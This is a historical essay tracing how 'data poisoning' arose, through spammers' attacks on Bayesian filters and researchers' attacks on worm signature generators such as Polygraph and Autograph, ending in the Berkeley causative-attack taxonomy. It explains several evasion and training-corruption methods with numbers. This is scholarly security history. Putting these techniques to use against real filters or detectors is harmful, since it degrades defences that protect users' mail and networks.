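Spammers already controlled a share of the training examples for spam filters, a power that Kearns and Li had given their adversary by assumption. Between 2002 and 2006 the people who built and ran spam filters worked out what a spammer could do with that share, called it "poison" and measured it. They probably did this without drawing on the theory, since Stern and colleagues, who ran the most important of the experiments, cited neither Valiant nor Kearns and Li.

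### Filters spread, and odd words appear in spam

Graham acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that two research groups had presented Bayesian spam filters at a conference in 1998. The more effective of the two filters caught 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail, and he thought these results explained why few people had taken up the idea. His own filter did far better, and his essay of August 2002 prompted many others to build statistical filters. That December, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) counted more than 30 of them, including Apple's and MSN's. By March 2004, according to Stern and colleagues, most of the widely used spam-detection products had a classifier that users could train on their own mail.

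People began looking for weak points almost at once. In *Paul Graham on Fighting Spam*, a discussion on the technology news site Slashdot on 16 August 2002, one reader predicted that spammers would start "chucking in obscure (but valid) words". Another wasn't worried about spammers learning which words were innocent, because each spam that contained such words would make them look a little less innocent to the filter. He meant this as reassurance, but spammers could use the same effect to make innocent words useless as evidence of legitimate mail.

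Graham's answer in December addressed only whether padded spam would get through. His filter judged a message by the fifteen words furthest from neutral, so no number of neutral words like "onion" could outweigh "viagra". A spammer would need words from the recipient's own vocabulary, which a stranger couldn't guess.

Spammers added random words anyway. Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the free filter POPFile, showed an example in a talk that January. The spammer had put "macabre" and "macabro", among strings of digits, before the formatted message. By August, Graham had been seeing spam aimed at Bayesian filters for "a couple months". Some of it contained random dictionary words, and some contained long passages from books or news stories. He called this padding "chaff". His filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

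The padding may sometimes have worked. In November, SpamBayes users discussed a spam with random words in nearly white text, which the recipient would not notice. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, wrote that web addresses and headers usually identified such messages as spam, but apparently not this one.

By January 2004 the padding was common. In *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004), Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, said that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of it, whereas until recently he had seen one or two such messages a week. Steve Linford of the anti-spam group Spamhaus called the words "hash busters". Some filters compared a fingerprint, or hash, of each new message with those of known spam, and random words gave every copy a different hash. So spammers could have good reason to add the words even if this had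 no effect on Bayesian filters.

### What people first meant by "poison"

The earliest firmly dated use of "poisoning" for spam filters is in the title of a technical report, "Fooling and poisoning adaptive spam filters", which Graham-Cumming wrote for the security company Sophos in November 2003. Stern and colleagues cited it in March 2004. An earlier use may well survive in a mailing-list archive.

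On 16 December 2003, a user named Chuck Lewis wrote to the SpamBayes mailing list, puzzled by the strange words in his spam. He thought spammers might be trying to "poison" the statistics his filter was gathering, so that more spam would get through. Stone (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, replied that this would be "completely ineffective". He argued that a filter classifies a message by the words already in its statistics, so unknown words can't harm it. He also suggested counting the unknown words in a message as a sign of spam. Tim Peters, another contributor, asked whether "bedimmed" was a strong sign of legitimate mail for anyone.

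Later in the same thread, Kindred (2003) reversed Lewis's idea and suggested that the spammers might want the filter "to start treating everything as spam", as a kind of denial-of-service attack. He asked whether that would work. Stone's argument didn't answer this question. Training on "bedimmed" does no harm because hardly anyone's friends use the word, but a spammer could choose words that friends do use.

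The name "Bayes Poison" was in use by 14 January 2004, when Randy Fox wrote to the mailing list of MIMEDefang, a mail-filtering program. He had found the name while searching the web for information about random words in spam. As he understood it, the words would gradually fill the filter's database until spam and other mail looked much the same. Skoll (2004) replied in *Random Word Spam* that he had not seen this happen. He said that a well-designed database discards rare words from time to time, and that the poison words were so odd that when they recurred, his filter treated them as signs of spam. He was also testing a rule that penalized any run of 15 lower-case words, but warned that it could penalize legitimate mail written without capitals.

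The day before, Delio had written that random words were meant to disguise a spam as personal mail and to "poison the checklist", so that the filter would come to treat words like "Amazon" and "fish" as signs of spam.

In these early examples people nearly always wrote of poisoning the filter's statistics, database or checklist. Lewis expected more spam to get through and Delio expected lost mail, but both were describing damage to what the filter had learned. Freedom to Tinker used the verb in the same way in June 2004, when it discussed how a spammer might "poison a particular word". This usage is close to the modern meaning and is good evidence for the spam-filter account.

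The noun "Bayes poison" had a less stable meaning and soon referred to the added words themselves, whatever effect the writer had in mind. Most early tests measured only whether such words could get a spam message past the filter.

### Getting one message through

At a 2004 spam conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming reported two attacks on POPFile. In the first, which he called passive, he added random words to a short spam and used no feedback about what happened to it. He later summarized the result, saying that the filter let through 0.04% of the messages.

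The second attack was active, meaning that the sender learned which messages had arrived:

1. He sent one user the same short spam 10,000 times, with different random words in each copy.
2. Every copy contained a web bug, a remote image that the user's mail program would fetch when it displayed the message. The request for the image told him that the copy had got through.
3. He trained a second filter on the words in the successful copies. A BBC article that Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quoted called this the "evil" filter.
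4. From this he found a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter.

The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled people. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a 2004 thread on a Python mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The same words would not have worked against most other people's filters. The contributor had also very occasionally seen an easier method, in which the spammer replied to the victim's post on a public mailing list and left the victim's own text in the message.

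An active attack needs thousands of messages for each victim, and it fails if the victim's mail program doesn't load remote images. It trains the attacker's own filter and doesn't depend on corrupting the victim's training data. Graham-Cumming nevertheless classed both the passive and the active attack as poisoning.

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether ordinary words would work better than obscure ones. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They also tried CRM114, another free filter, training it only on its mistakes, as its documentation recommended. They took a very short spam message advertising spyware removal and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length, first with words from a dictionary and then with common English words.

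CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes let through 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words. With 50 common words, it classed none as ham but was "unsure" about 984. With 100 dictionary words, it also classed none as ham but was unsure about 978. Graham-Cumming's later summary, that 50 words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, is therefore right only if "unsure" counts as getting past. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement cut the number let through with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

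The SpamBayes developers found these results hard to believe. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on their mailing list, Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test spam had almost no headers. A real message picks up headers from every mail server it passes through, and the filter uses them. He also suspected that 3,000 public messages contained many more common words than one person's mail. In the same thread, Meyer (2004) objected to mixing messages from different collections and to a word list from which Wittel and Wu had removed words that suggested spam.

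Meyer then repeated the test, first with public mail and then with his own. The table shows how many versions out of 1,000 SpamBayes classed as ham, followed by how many it classed as unsure. All the added words are common.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, his own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 984 | 319 / 674 | 0 / 343 |
| 100 | 943 / 57 | 781 / 219 | 0 / 495 |
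| 200 | 1,000 / 0 | 986 / 14 | 0 / 613 |
| 400 | 1,000 / 0 | 975 / 25 | 0 / 827 |

On public mail the attack worked about as well as Wittel and Wu had found, and with 50 words it worked better. On Meyer's own mail, the filter classed none of the 21,000 padded messages as ham, whichever of three ways he trained it. This supports Graham's point about personal vocabularies, although one developer's mailbox is a small sample and "unsure" messages still take up the user's time.

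Wittel and Wu didn't test what would happen if users trained their filters on the padded spam, but they recommended studying it, particularly the effect on false positives. Pitt expected common words to become "neutral or even spammy" with continued training, and he saw this as a reason the attack would stop working.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), worked on a much larger scale, training two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. They used naive Bayes, the type most spam filters used, and a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both give every word a weight, add up the weights in a message and compare the total with a threshold. A good word is one whose weight counts towards legitimate mail.

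Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they made a message look more like spam. The best passive method was to choose words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam. With word counts from Reuters news stories, adding 112 such words was enough to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter.

An attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer words. He starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. He changes the accepted message one word at a time, making it more like the blocked one, until the filter blocks it too. This message is just over the spam threshold. He then tests each word in a dictionary by adding it alone to this message, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. About 3,000 test messages produced a list of good words, 59 of which would get half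 the blocked spam past naive Bayes. A longer search, using about 62,000 test messages, found the strongest words, and 29 of those were enough. The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail but was easier to attack, with only 20 words needed after the shorter search and 9 after the longer one.

Under the attacks, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on another 5,000 messages, in which the spam contained the good words, and both blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they knew of.

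### Spoiling the filter

Stern and colleagues had already found, in March 2004, that training on spam padded with ordinary English words could do harm. They wanted to know what would happen if the biggest spammers all padded their messages this way.

They used Ling-spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, divided into ten parts. They trained a naive Bayes filter on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. For poison they used a list of the 1,000 most common English words, compiled for people learning the language. They added two randomly chosen words from the list to the subject line of every spam message and 100 to the body, and left the legitimate messages unchanged. Of the listed words, 982 occurred in the collection, and they made up 43% of all the words in it.

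With about 100 draws from 1,000 words, each word on the list ended up in roughly one more spam in ten. Suppose a word had been in 5% of the legitimate messages and 1% of the spam. The SpamBayes formula would have given it a score of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17,

which is good evidence of legitimate mail. After the padding it is in about 10.5% of the spam, and its score is

0.105 / (0.105 + 0.05) ≈ 0.68,

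which counts against any message that contains it. Stern and colleagues' filter also took account of how common spam was overall, but its estimates moved in the same direction.

They showed that padding cannot make any listed word better evidence that a message is legitimate, because it makes the word more common in spam and leaves it as common as before in legitimate mail. A message containing listed words will therefore look at least as much like spam as it did before, and almost any message in English contains some.

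They tested one version of the filter that used every word and another that discarded uninformative words. In the table, precision is the share of messages classed as spam that really are spam. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the size of the collection.

| Filter and training data | Precision | Spam caught | Legitimate messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, clean | 84.7% | 99.6% | about 87 |
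| All words, poisoned | 67.1% | 100% | about 235 |
| Informative words only, clean | 94.5% | 99.6% | about 28 |
| Informative words only, poisoned | 84.5% | 100% | about 88 |

The fall in precision understates the effect on users, because the number of legitimate messages lost roughly tripled in both versions. The clean and poisoned tests used the same legitimate messages, so the extra losses came entirely from what the filter had learned. The test spam also contained the padding, and the poisoned filters caught all of it. The attack was worse than useless for evasion, but it worked as a way to corrupt the training data, even though every message was correctly labeled.

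Stern and colleagues did not think the attack was an immediate danger. In their experiment, all the spam the filter learned from was padded, but a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would change slowly. A new filter would be more vulnerable. The attack would also require spammers to cooperate, but padding made a message more likely to be caught, so any spammer who left it out would get more mail delivered than his competitors. Stern and colleagues compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people could gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting.

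The obvious defence was to ignore common words, but in a short message that might leave only the headers to judge by. They preferred to score each word partly by its "trustworthiness", which depends on how likely a stranger is to guess that the user writes or receives it. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards 0.5 and would not adjust the scores of words that are hard to guess, such as friends' names and unusual interests.

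Their results seem to conflict with Lowd and Meek's, since training on padded spam made their filter unusable but made Lowd and Meek's filters effective again. The difference is probably in the data. Lowd and Meek's filters had learned from half a million messages before they were trained on padded ones. Lowd and Meek also chose how heavily to weight the new messages so that the filters did well on both padded and ordinary mail. They reported only how much spam the retrained filters blocked, so their figures don't show directly how many legitimate messages the filters rejected.

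### "Does Bayesian poisoning exist?"

By 2006 the companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether poisoning worked, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their views matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said it worked. Postini warned that users who corrected the filter's mistakes would cause false positives by teaching it that good words were bad. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the tricks had "little (if any) success", and Graham had taken a similar view.

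The published tests didn't fully support either side. Random words were useless in most tests, but carefully chosen words sometimes worked, and attacks with feedback worked very well. Graham-Cumming then added his own attack, which relied on training but was meant to get spam delivered. If a spammer sends huge numbers of spams that each contain one unique, meaningless word, every real spam word appears in a smaller share of the spam, and its score falls.

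Under the SpamBayes formula, for example, a word found in 20% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail scores about 0.995. If 100 spams without the word arrive for every real spam, the word appears in only about 0.2% of all spam and its score falls to about 0.66.

To test this, he used a simple Bayesian filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. He ran 6,658 legitimate messages and 3,417 spams from his own mail through it, and it caught 99.80% of the spam. Then he mixed in the one-word spams. Each had a body of eight random letters and the headers of a real spam, so the filter always classified it as spam. He tried 10 of these for every real spam, then 20, and so on up to 100.

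With 40 extra messages for every real spam, the filter stopped marking one legitimate message as spam, the first sign that spam scores were falling. With 100, it caught only about 97% of the spam. At that rate, 341,700 extra messages got 101 of the 3,417 real spams delivered, or about 3,400 extra messages for each one. Either purging rare words from the database or training on only some messages would stop the attack.

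He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Experience with working filters supported this view. In *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, Blosser and Josephsen (2004) described a Bayesian filter they had run since April 2003 for more than 2,000 accounts at VHA, an American alliance of hospitals. All the accounts shared one word list, which should have made it an attractive target. They estimated that the filter blocked 98% to 99% of spam. Although legitimate mail there sometimes mentioned Viagra, users had reported only two legitimate business messages lost. They thought Bayesian filters had an undeserved bad reputation, partly because "poisoning attacks" had succeeded against some early ones.

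Five months after his verdict, Graham-Cumming helped to publish an attack that took much less effort. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) exploited the fact that POPFile, unlike SpamBayes, counted every repetition of a word within a message, both when it classified the message and when it learned from it.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a spam message for cheap drugs that POPFile had caught, with odds of about 5,800 to 1 that it was spam, and added the word "one" 1,000 times. On their figures "one" was nearly neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam. Each repetition multiplied the odds of ham by 0.536/0.464, or about 1.15, so a thousand repetitions multiplied them by about 10⁶², and POPFile delivered the message. By the same arithmetic, 61 repetitions would have been enough. The spammer didn't need to know the victim's vocabulary,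 because among the 100 most common words that POPFile didn't ignore, between 50% and 80% counted towards ham for the long-time users they examined.

The second half of the attack began when the user corrected the mistake. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spams, which contained "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each. POPFile accepted all three, and they reclassified them as spam, as a user normally would. POPFile then classed as spam a friendly note that it had previously accepted, in which a man thanked his correspondent, promised to look at something next week and wished him a nice weekend. (The article gives this note exactly the same spam probability as the drug advertisement, which looks like a copying error.)

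They had picked the three words to match that note, but a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could have hit on them by chance. They warned that with 10,000 repetitions, correcting the false positive might not undo the damage, though each spam would grow by more than 58 kilobytes. Limiting how often a word could count in one message would have stopped both parts of the attack.

### The same word for two moments

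The table below sorts these attacks by when they work, which the names people gave them at the time don't reveal.

| Attack | Names at the time | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random or common words to disguise a spam | "Bayes poison" (Stern and colleagues), "chaff" (Graham), "passive" poisoning (Graham-Cumming) | At filtering |
| Finding good words with test messages | "active" poisoning (Graham-Cumming), "good word attack" (Lowd and Meek) | At filtering |
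| Turning common words into signs of spam | "poisoning" (Stern and colleagues), "type II" attack (Graham-Cumming) | After training |
| Diluting spam words with one-word spams | "poisoning" (Graham-Cumming) | After training |
| Repeating one word 1,000 times | "blinding" (Guillion and Graham-Cumming) | At filtering, and again after training |

Some writers used the word in both senses in the same work. Stern and colleagues introduced "Bayes poison" as evasion, then titled their next section "Poisoning Classifiers" and used the word there for manipulating the filter's probabilities. Graham-Cumming listed Lowd and Meek's attacks under poisoning, though those attacks needed no training, and a few lines later wrote that retraining worked even when the retraining data had been "poisoned". Conversely, a slide from SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, described Stern and colleagues' attack, including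 the step in which users train on the spam, under the heading "Bayes Evasion Theory".

The case for the spam-filter account is still strong. By March 2004, about two years before the worm-detection attack that NIST treats as the first, people in this community had described a practical way to corrupt a filter's training data, demonstrated the harm on real e-mail and called it poisoning. Saying that they had defined data poisoning would be too strong, because they used the same name for tricks that left the training data untouched. They also showed only that such corruption was possible, not that any spammer intended it.

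## The view that the idea came from attacks on worm and intrusion detectors

The researchers who studied intrusion and worm detectors assumed an attacker who wanted to corrupt the training data. Some of the data these detectors learned from came from the attackers they were meant to catch, and by 2006 several groups had worked out how an attacker could make them learn the wrong thing.

### An insider who changes slowly

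An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags whatever differs from it. SRI International, a research institute in California, built an early one called IDES to detect security violations on a computer as they happened. In *IDES* (1988), Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues described how the system learned the behaviour of users and remote machines over time and looked for departures from that behaviour. They wanted the system to catch insiders as well as outsiders.

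A detector has to keep learning because people's habits change, but this gives an insider a way to mislead it. Suppose a much simpler detector than IDES flags any clerk who copies over 20% more files than in the week before. A clerk who normally copies 100 files a week would be flagged if he suddenly copied 10,000. If he copies 15% more each week, however, he reaches 10,000 after 33 weeks without being flagged, and the detector's records are accurate throughout.

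By 1998, researchers who built profiles of computer users had listed among their difficulties the need for a detector to adapt to changes in a user's habits while still recognising hostile actions and not adapting to them. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, called the danger of adapting to hostile actions "detraining" and wrote that it had been a serious concern to designers of military systems. The 1998 requirement is good evidence that designers knew of the risk, but it doesn't describe a repeatable attack.

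### Learning to recognise a worm

The reproducible attacks came from work on computer worms, which exploit software flaws to copy themselves to other machines. A network's owner can block a worm using a signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm's traffic but not in normal traffic. In the early 2000s, experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. In *Autograph* (2004), Kim and Karp described a signature generator, a system that learns these patterns from captured traffic.

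Autograph and its early rivals looked for one long string of bytes common to all copies of a worm. A worm that scrambled itself differently each time would have no such string. But it would usually still contain several short ones, because the flaw it exploited required them, as Newsome, Karp and Song found in *Polygraph* (2005). Their generator, also called Polygraph, worked like this:

1. A separate program, the flow classifier, sorts network connections (or "flows") into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. It may treat a flow as suspicious because it went to a decoy machine that has no legitimate visitors, or because the sender had been probing many addresses.
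2. Polygraph finds short strings that recur in the suspicious pool.
3. It combines them into a signature and uses the innocuous pool to estimate how much normal traffic the signature would block.

A "conjunction" signature matches a flow that contains every string on a list. A second type also requires the strings to appear in a certain order. A third, the Bayes signature, scores each string and adds up the scores, much as a spam filter does. For one worm that attacked the Apache web server, the best single string also occurred in 0.008% of normal web requests. Requiring all the worm's fixed strings together cut this to 0.0024%.

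The two pools are training data, like Graham's two piles of mail, but Polygraph relied on an automatic classifier that its designers expected to make mistakes. They found that Bayes signatures still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was harmless traffic included by accident.

### Poison in the innocuous pool

Newsome and colleagues also described possible attacks on Polygraph, including one under the heading "Innocuous Pool Poisoning". After writing a worm, the attacker works out which signature Polygraph would generate for it. He then sends harmless traffic that matches this signature, hoping some of it will enter the innocuous pool. When he releases the worm, Polygraph may reject the right signature because its check suggests that the signature would block a lot of normal traffic.

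They proposed two defences. The first was for Polygraph to use an innocuous pool that was perhaps a month old, so that the attacker would have to wait a month between planting the traffic and releasing the worm. If the flaw was already known, this delay would give people time to fix it. The second was for many monitors to each collect their own pool, so that the attacker would have to poison all of them.

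In this heading, unlike in "Bayes poison", the word can only mean the corruption of training data. But Newsome and colleagues discussed the attack without trying it.

They did try a different attack on Polygraph's training, the "coincidental-pattern attack". Their Apache worm had about 900 bytes that could take any value, and they filled each with one of only two values. Copies of the worm then had many strings in common by chance, which Polygraph wrongly treated as essential parts of the worm. Polygraph needed more samples than before to produce conjunction signatures that recognised new copies, but its Bayes signatures were unaffected. This was also data poisoning by the modern definition, so NIST's date of 2006 for the first known attack looks about a year late.

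### A malicious teacher

Theories of learning often assume that examples come from nature, which is indifferent, or from a helpful teacher who chooses them to speed up learning. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song argued that a worm detector has a "malicious teacher", since the worm's author writes many of its examples. (Kearns and Li's teacher had been only "occasionally faulty".)

They concentrated on what they called a "delusive" adversary, whose examples are all correctly labeled, so checking the labels is no defence. For example, the network's owner could closely monitor a vulnerable server and put a flow into the suspicious pool only if it took over the server. This would keep harmless traffic out of the pool, but the worm's author would still decide what else the worm contained.

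In a "red herring" attack, he adds features that the worm doesn't need, so that the signature comes to depend on them. The random version works like this. The attacker picks α useless features and includes each one in any given copy of the worm with probability p. After Polygraph has captured s copies, about α·p^s of these features have occurred in every copy, and a conjunction signature will require them all. A new copy has all of them with a probability of p raised to that number. The signature therefore misses a fraction of new copies equal to

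1 − p^(α·p^s).

With α = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 100, roughly 242 of the 400 features appear in all 100 copies, since 0.995^100 is about 0.606. The chance that a new copy has all 242 is 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so the signature misses about 70% of new copies. Each feature is absent from only one copy in 200, but a new copy will usually lack at least one of the 242.

The effect weakens as Polygraph captures more copies. By the same formula, the signature misses about 15% of new copies after 500 samples and just over 1% after 1,000. Newsome and colleagues tested the attack with a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they filled with 400 two-byte features, and the results agreed with the formula.

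In a more aggressive version, every copy starts with all 400 features. As soon as a signature appears, the worm drops one feature, so the signature no longer matches. When Polygraph corrects the signature, the worm drops another. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm with a million vulnerable targets and a defender who watched 1,000 addresses and could distribute new signatures instantly. A scrambled worm without red herrings infected 4,990 machines before the defender had the five samples needed for a correct signature. Dropping features one at a time raised the number of infected machines to 330,000, and the random version, with p = 0.999, raised it to 305,000.

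Red herrings didn't work against Bayes signatures, because Polygraph set their threshold using normal traffic, which didn't contain the useless features. So Newsome and colleagues devised another attack, in which the worm includes strings from normal traffic.

Suppose ten strings each occur in 5% of normal requests, usually together, and each copy of the worm contains three of them, chosen at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of worms, six times as often as in normal traffic. Polygraph in effect multiplies such ratios, so a normal request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A worm gets only 6³, or 216, from its three borrowed strings. If the strings the worm needs in order to work occur in every copy and in 0.008% of normal traffic, they multiply its score by 12,500, to 2.7 million. The harmless request still scores higher than the worm, so any threshold low enough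 to catch the worm also blocks the request. Collecting more worms doesn't help.

This attack also defeated one of the defences from the year before, which was to use month-old traffic as the innocuous pool. An attacker could plant suitable strings in the pool long before he had found a flaw to exploit.

Newsome and colleagues wrote that machine learning researchers had paid little attention to adversaries who construct examples to prevent learning. They suggested their attack would work on spam filters, for example by filling spam with the words of a job offer. Stern and colleagues had damaged a spam filter with correctly labeled messages two years earlier.

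### Harmless traffic with the wrong label

Other attackers could rely on the flow classifier's mistakes. In *Polygraph*, harmless traffic entered the suspicious pool by accident. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues considered what would happen if the worm put it there on purpose in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006).

Their worm sends a fake along with every copy of itself. The fake looks like the worm but lacks the strings needed to exploit the flaw, so it can't infect anything. Both arrive from the same infected machine at about the same time, and a classifier that watches for visits to decoys or for probing will usually label both suspicious. The attacker can therefore predict that the classifier will mislabel the fake, even though he doesn't write the label himself.

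The fakes spoil each kind of signature in a different way. Polygraph groups similar flows before it generates conjunction signatures. Each fake shares some random strings with its own worm and with no other, so Polygraph tends to group the two and produce a signature that matches only them.

To attack Bayes signatures, Perdisci and colleagues took strings that were fairly common in normal requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which occurred in about 12% of them. They cut each string into overlapping pieces and scattered the pieces through the fakes. Polygraph scored every piece separately, so a normal request containing the whole string received the combined score of all the pieces. In one test with ten worms and ten fakes, the highest threshold that still caught the worms also blocked 11.74% of normal requests. Every higher threshold they tried missed all the worms.

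They then attacked all the signature types together, with two different pairs of strings. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Signature type | First pair, one fake per worm | First pair, two fakes | Second pair, one fake | Second pair, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Strings in order | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
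| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that one fake per worm, or 50% noise, could defeat Polygraph most of the time. This holds for most of the signature types when used alone, but a defender who generated all three would have had at least one useful signature in more than half of the trials, and the attacker needed two fakes per worm to change that. They ran the tests on their own version of Polygraph, written from the published description, because the original software wasn't public. Even so, their result contrasts sharply with the 80% accidental noise that Bayes signatures could tolerate. Learning theorists had found the same difference between random mistakes and deliberate ones.

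Newsome and colleagues replied that a reliable classifier, such as a closely observed server, would keep the fakes out. Perdisci and colleagues had set such methods aside because they worked largely against worms that attacked applications, and not against those that attacked the operating system itself.

*Paragraph* appeared in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (Zamboni and Kruegel, 2006), the proceedings of a conference in Hamburg, directly after Chung and Mok's paper on "allergy attacks". Chung and Mok's attacker doesn't need a worm at all. He wants the generator to produce a signature for normal traffic, so that the network blocks its own legitimate visitors. Against Autograph, the attack went as follows:

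1. The attacker's machines try to connect to many addresses, and Autograph classifies them as scanners.
2. They then connect to the protected network and send pieces of an ordinary request for one of its web pages. Autograph puts whatever a scanner sends into the suspicious pool.
3. Autograph finds the same pieces in many suspicious flows and makes signatures from them.
4. The network applies the signatures and turns away people who request the page.

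Chung and Mok simulated this with recorded traffic from two machines and three pages on their university department's website. They made the test harder by first giving Autograph a blacklist of strings from the target requests, which it could not use as signatures. The attack evaded the blacklist by sending random pieces that straddled two blacklisted strings. When the pieces met Autograph's minimum signature length, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature, whatever the settings. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

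Even if new signatures are compared with a large collection of normal traffic, an attacker can target traffic that doesn't exist yet. For example, the web addresses of news stories often contain the date, and a signature based on next week's date matches nothing in this week's traffic. Chung and Mok (2007) presented two advanced attacks that such comparisons can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

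The builders of signature generators had anticipated this danger. Chung and Mok quoted Kim and Karp's remark in *Autograph* that attackers might "deliberately submit innocuous traffic to the system". They also found the phrase "intentional data pollution" in *An Architecture for Generating Semantics-Aware Signatures* by Yegneswaran, Giffin and colleagues (2005), which describes a generator called Nemean. The designers of a third system, EarlyBird, had described the attack on future traffic. But Chung and Mok had not seen anyone demonstrate the practical effect on a real system.

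### Working attacks, few targets

Of the four accounts, this one has the most precise evidence of how an attacker could corrupt training data. The worm papers state what the attacker controls, how his examples enter the training data and what the system then gets wrong. They also cover both of the aims that later writers would distinguish. Red herrings let a worm through, while allergy attacks make the defence block legitimate traffic.

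The account is weaker as a claim that these attacks came first. Kim and Karp presented *Autograph* in August 2004, five months after Stern and colleagues reported their experiment on spam filters. The warning that a detector might adapt to an insider's hostile behaviour is older, but it falls far short of a worked-out attack.

There were also hardly any systems to attack. Newsome and colleagues acknowledged in *Paragraph* that no automatic signature generator was in wide use yet, and that all copies of a given worm looked nearly identical. Worm authors had no reason to mislead a defence that few networks had. Spam filters, by contrast, were already learning from real spammers' messages every day. If data poisoning requires a real attacker and a real victim, these papers are unusually well-tested predictions of it.

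The researchers also did not agree on a name for the attack. Perdisci and colleagues wrote of "noise injection" and of polluting the suspicious pool. Chung and Mok used "poisonous" once, to describe the harmful signatures the system produced rather than the data it received. Newsome and colleagues wrote of poisoning both pools, but they called the planted examples "chaff", a word Graham had used for the padding in a single spam message. They did not use "poisoning" for red herrings, although these corrupted the training data just as effectively.

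The three groups recognised that they were working on related problems. Newsome and colleagues compared their attacks with those of Perdisci and colleagues. Both Newsome's group and Chung and Mok cited the more general scheme that Barreno and colleagues had published in March 2006. Chung and Mok thought their allergy attack was similar to one of the scheme's categories, the "causative, indiscriminate availability" attack.

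## How "causative attack" gave way to "data poisoning" in research papers

Chung and Mok took the label "causative, indiscriminate availability" from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that wanted one vocabulary for all attacks on learning systems. The group called attacks that influence training "causative." It still used the word in 2011, although some members had by then begun to write "poisoning" as well. In 2012 one of them, Blaine Nelson, helped define poisoning as a kind of causative attack.

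### Adversaries who left the training data alone

Two early papers on attacks against classifiers had "adversarial" in their titles, and both were about evasion. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and three colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*, which modelled a game between a classifier and someone trying to fool it. As Barreno and colleagues summarized the model, measuring each feature of an input counts against the classifier's owner, and changing one counts against the adversary. If each side knows everything about the other, and some further assumptions hold, the owner can work out the best defence. Biggio and Roli call this the first classifier designed with an adversary in mind. Its owner repeatedly retrains it on attacks the owner has simulated.

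A year later Lowd and Meek published *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their work on good words. In this paper, the learner is the attacker. He sends test inputs to a classifier that doesn't change, and uses its outputs to find the input he most prefers among those that get through. A spammer, for example, might prefer the message closest to the advertisement he wanted to send.

### Eight kinds of attack

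Barreno and colleagues brought attacks on training into the same scheme in March 2006. They distinguished an "attack", which targets a learning system, from an "intrusion", which targets the computers that the system protects. They then sorted attacks along three axes.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: alters training through the training data | Exploratory: leaves training alone and probes or studies the system |
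| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs get through | Availability: so many errors that the system is useless |
| Specificity | Targeted: aimed at one input or a few | Indiscriminate: any of a broad class of inputs will do |

One choice from each row gives eight kinds of attack. For example, putting red herrings in a worm is a causative integrity attack, and adding good words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack.

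For spam filters, a causative integrity attack is the least familiar combination. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which describes the scheme at greater length, gives an example. A spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order can't tell them apart. If it learns the harmless one as legitimate mail, it may let the advertisement through.

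Exploratory availability attacks were hard to find. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to cause a denial of service but has no control over training has easier ways to do it than attacking the learner.

"Causative" covers any attack that works through the training data, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the examples get in. The 2006 paper also used a plainer word, describing an adversary who maliciously "mis-trains" a system (the quotation marks are in the paper), but it did not use "poison".

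### What it costs to move the centre

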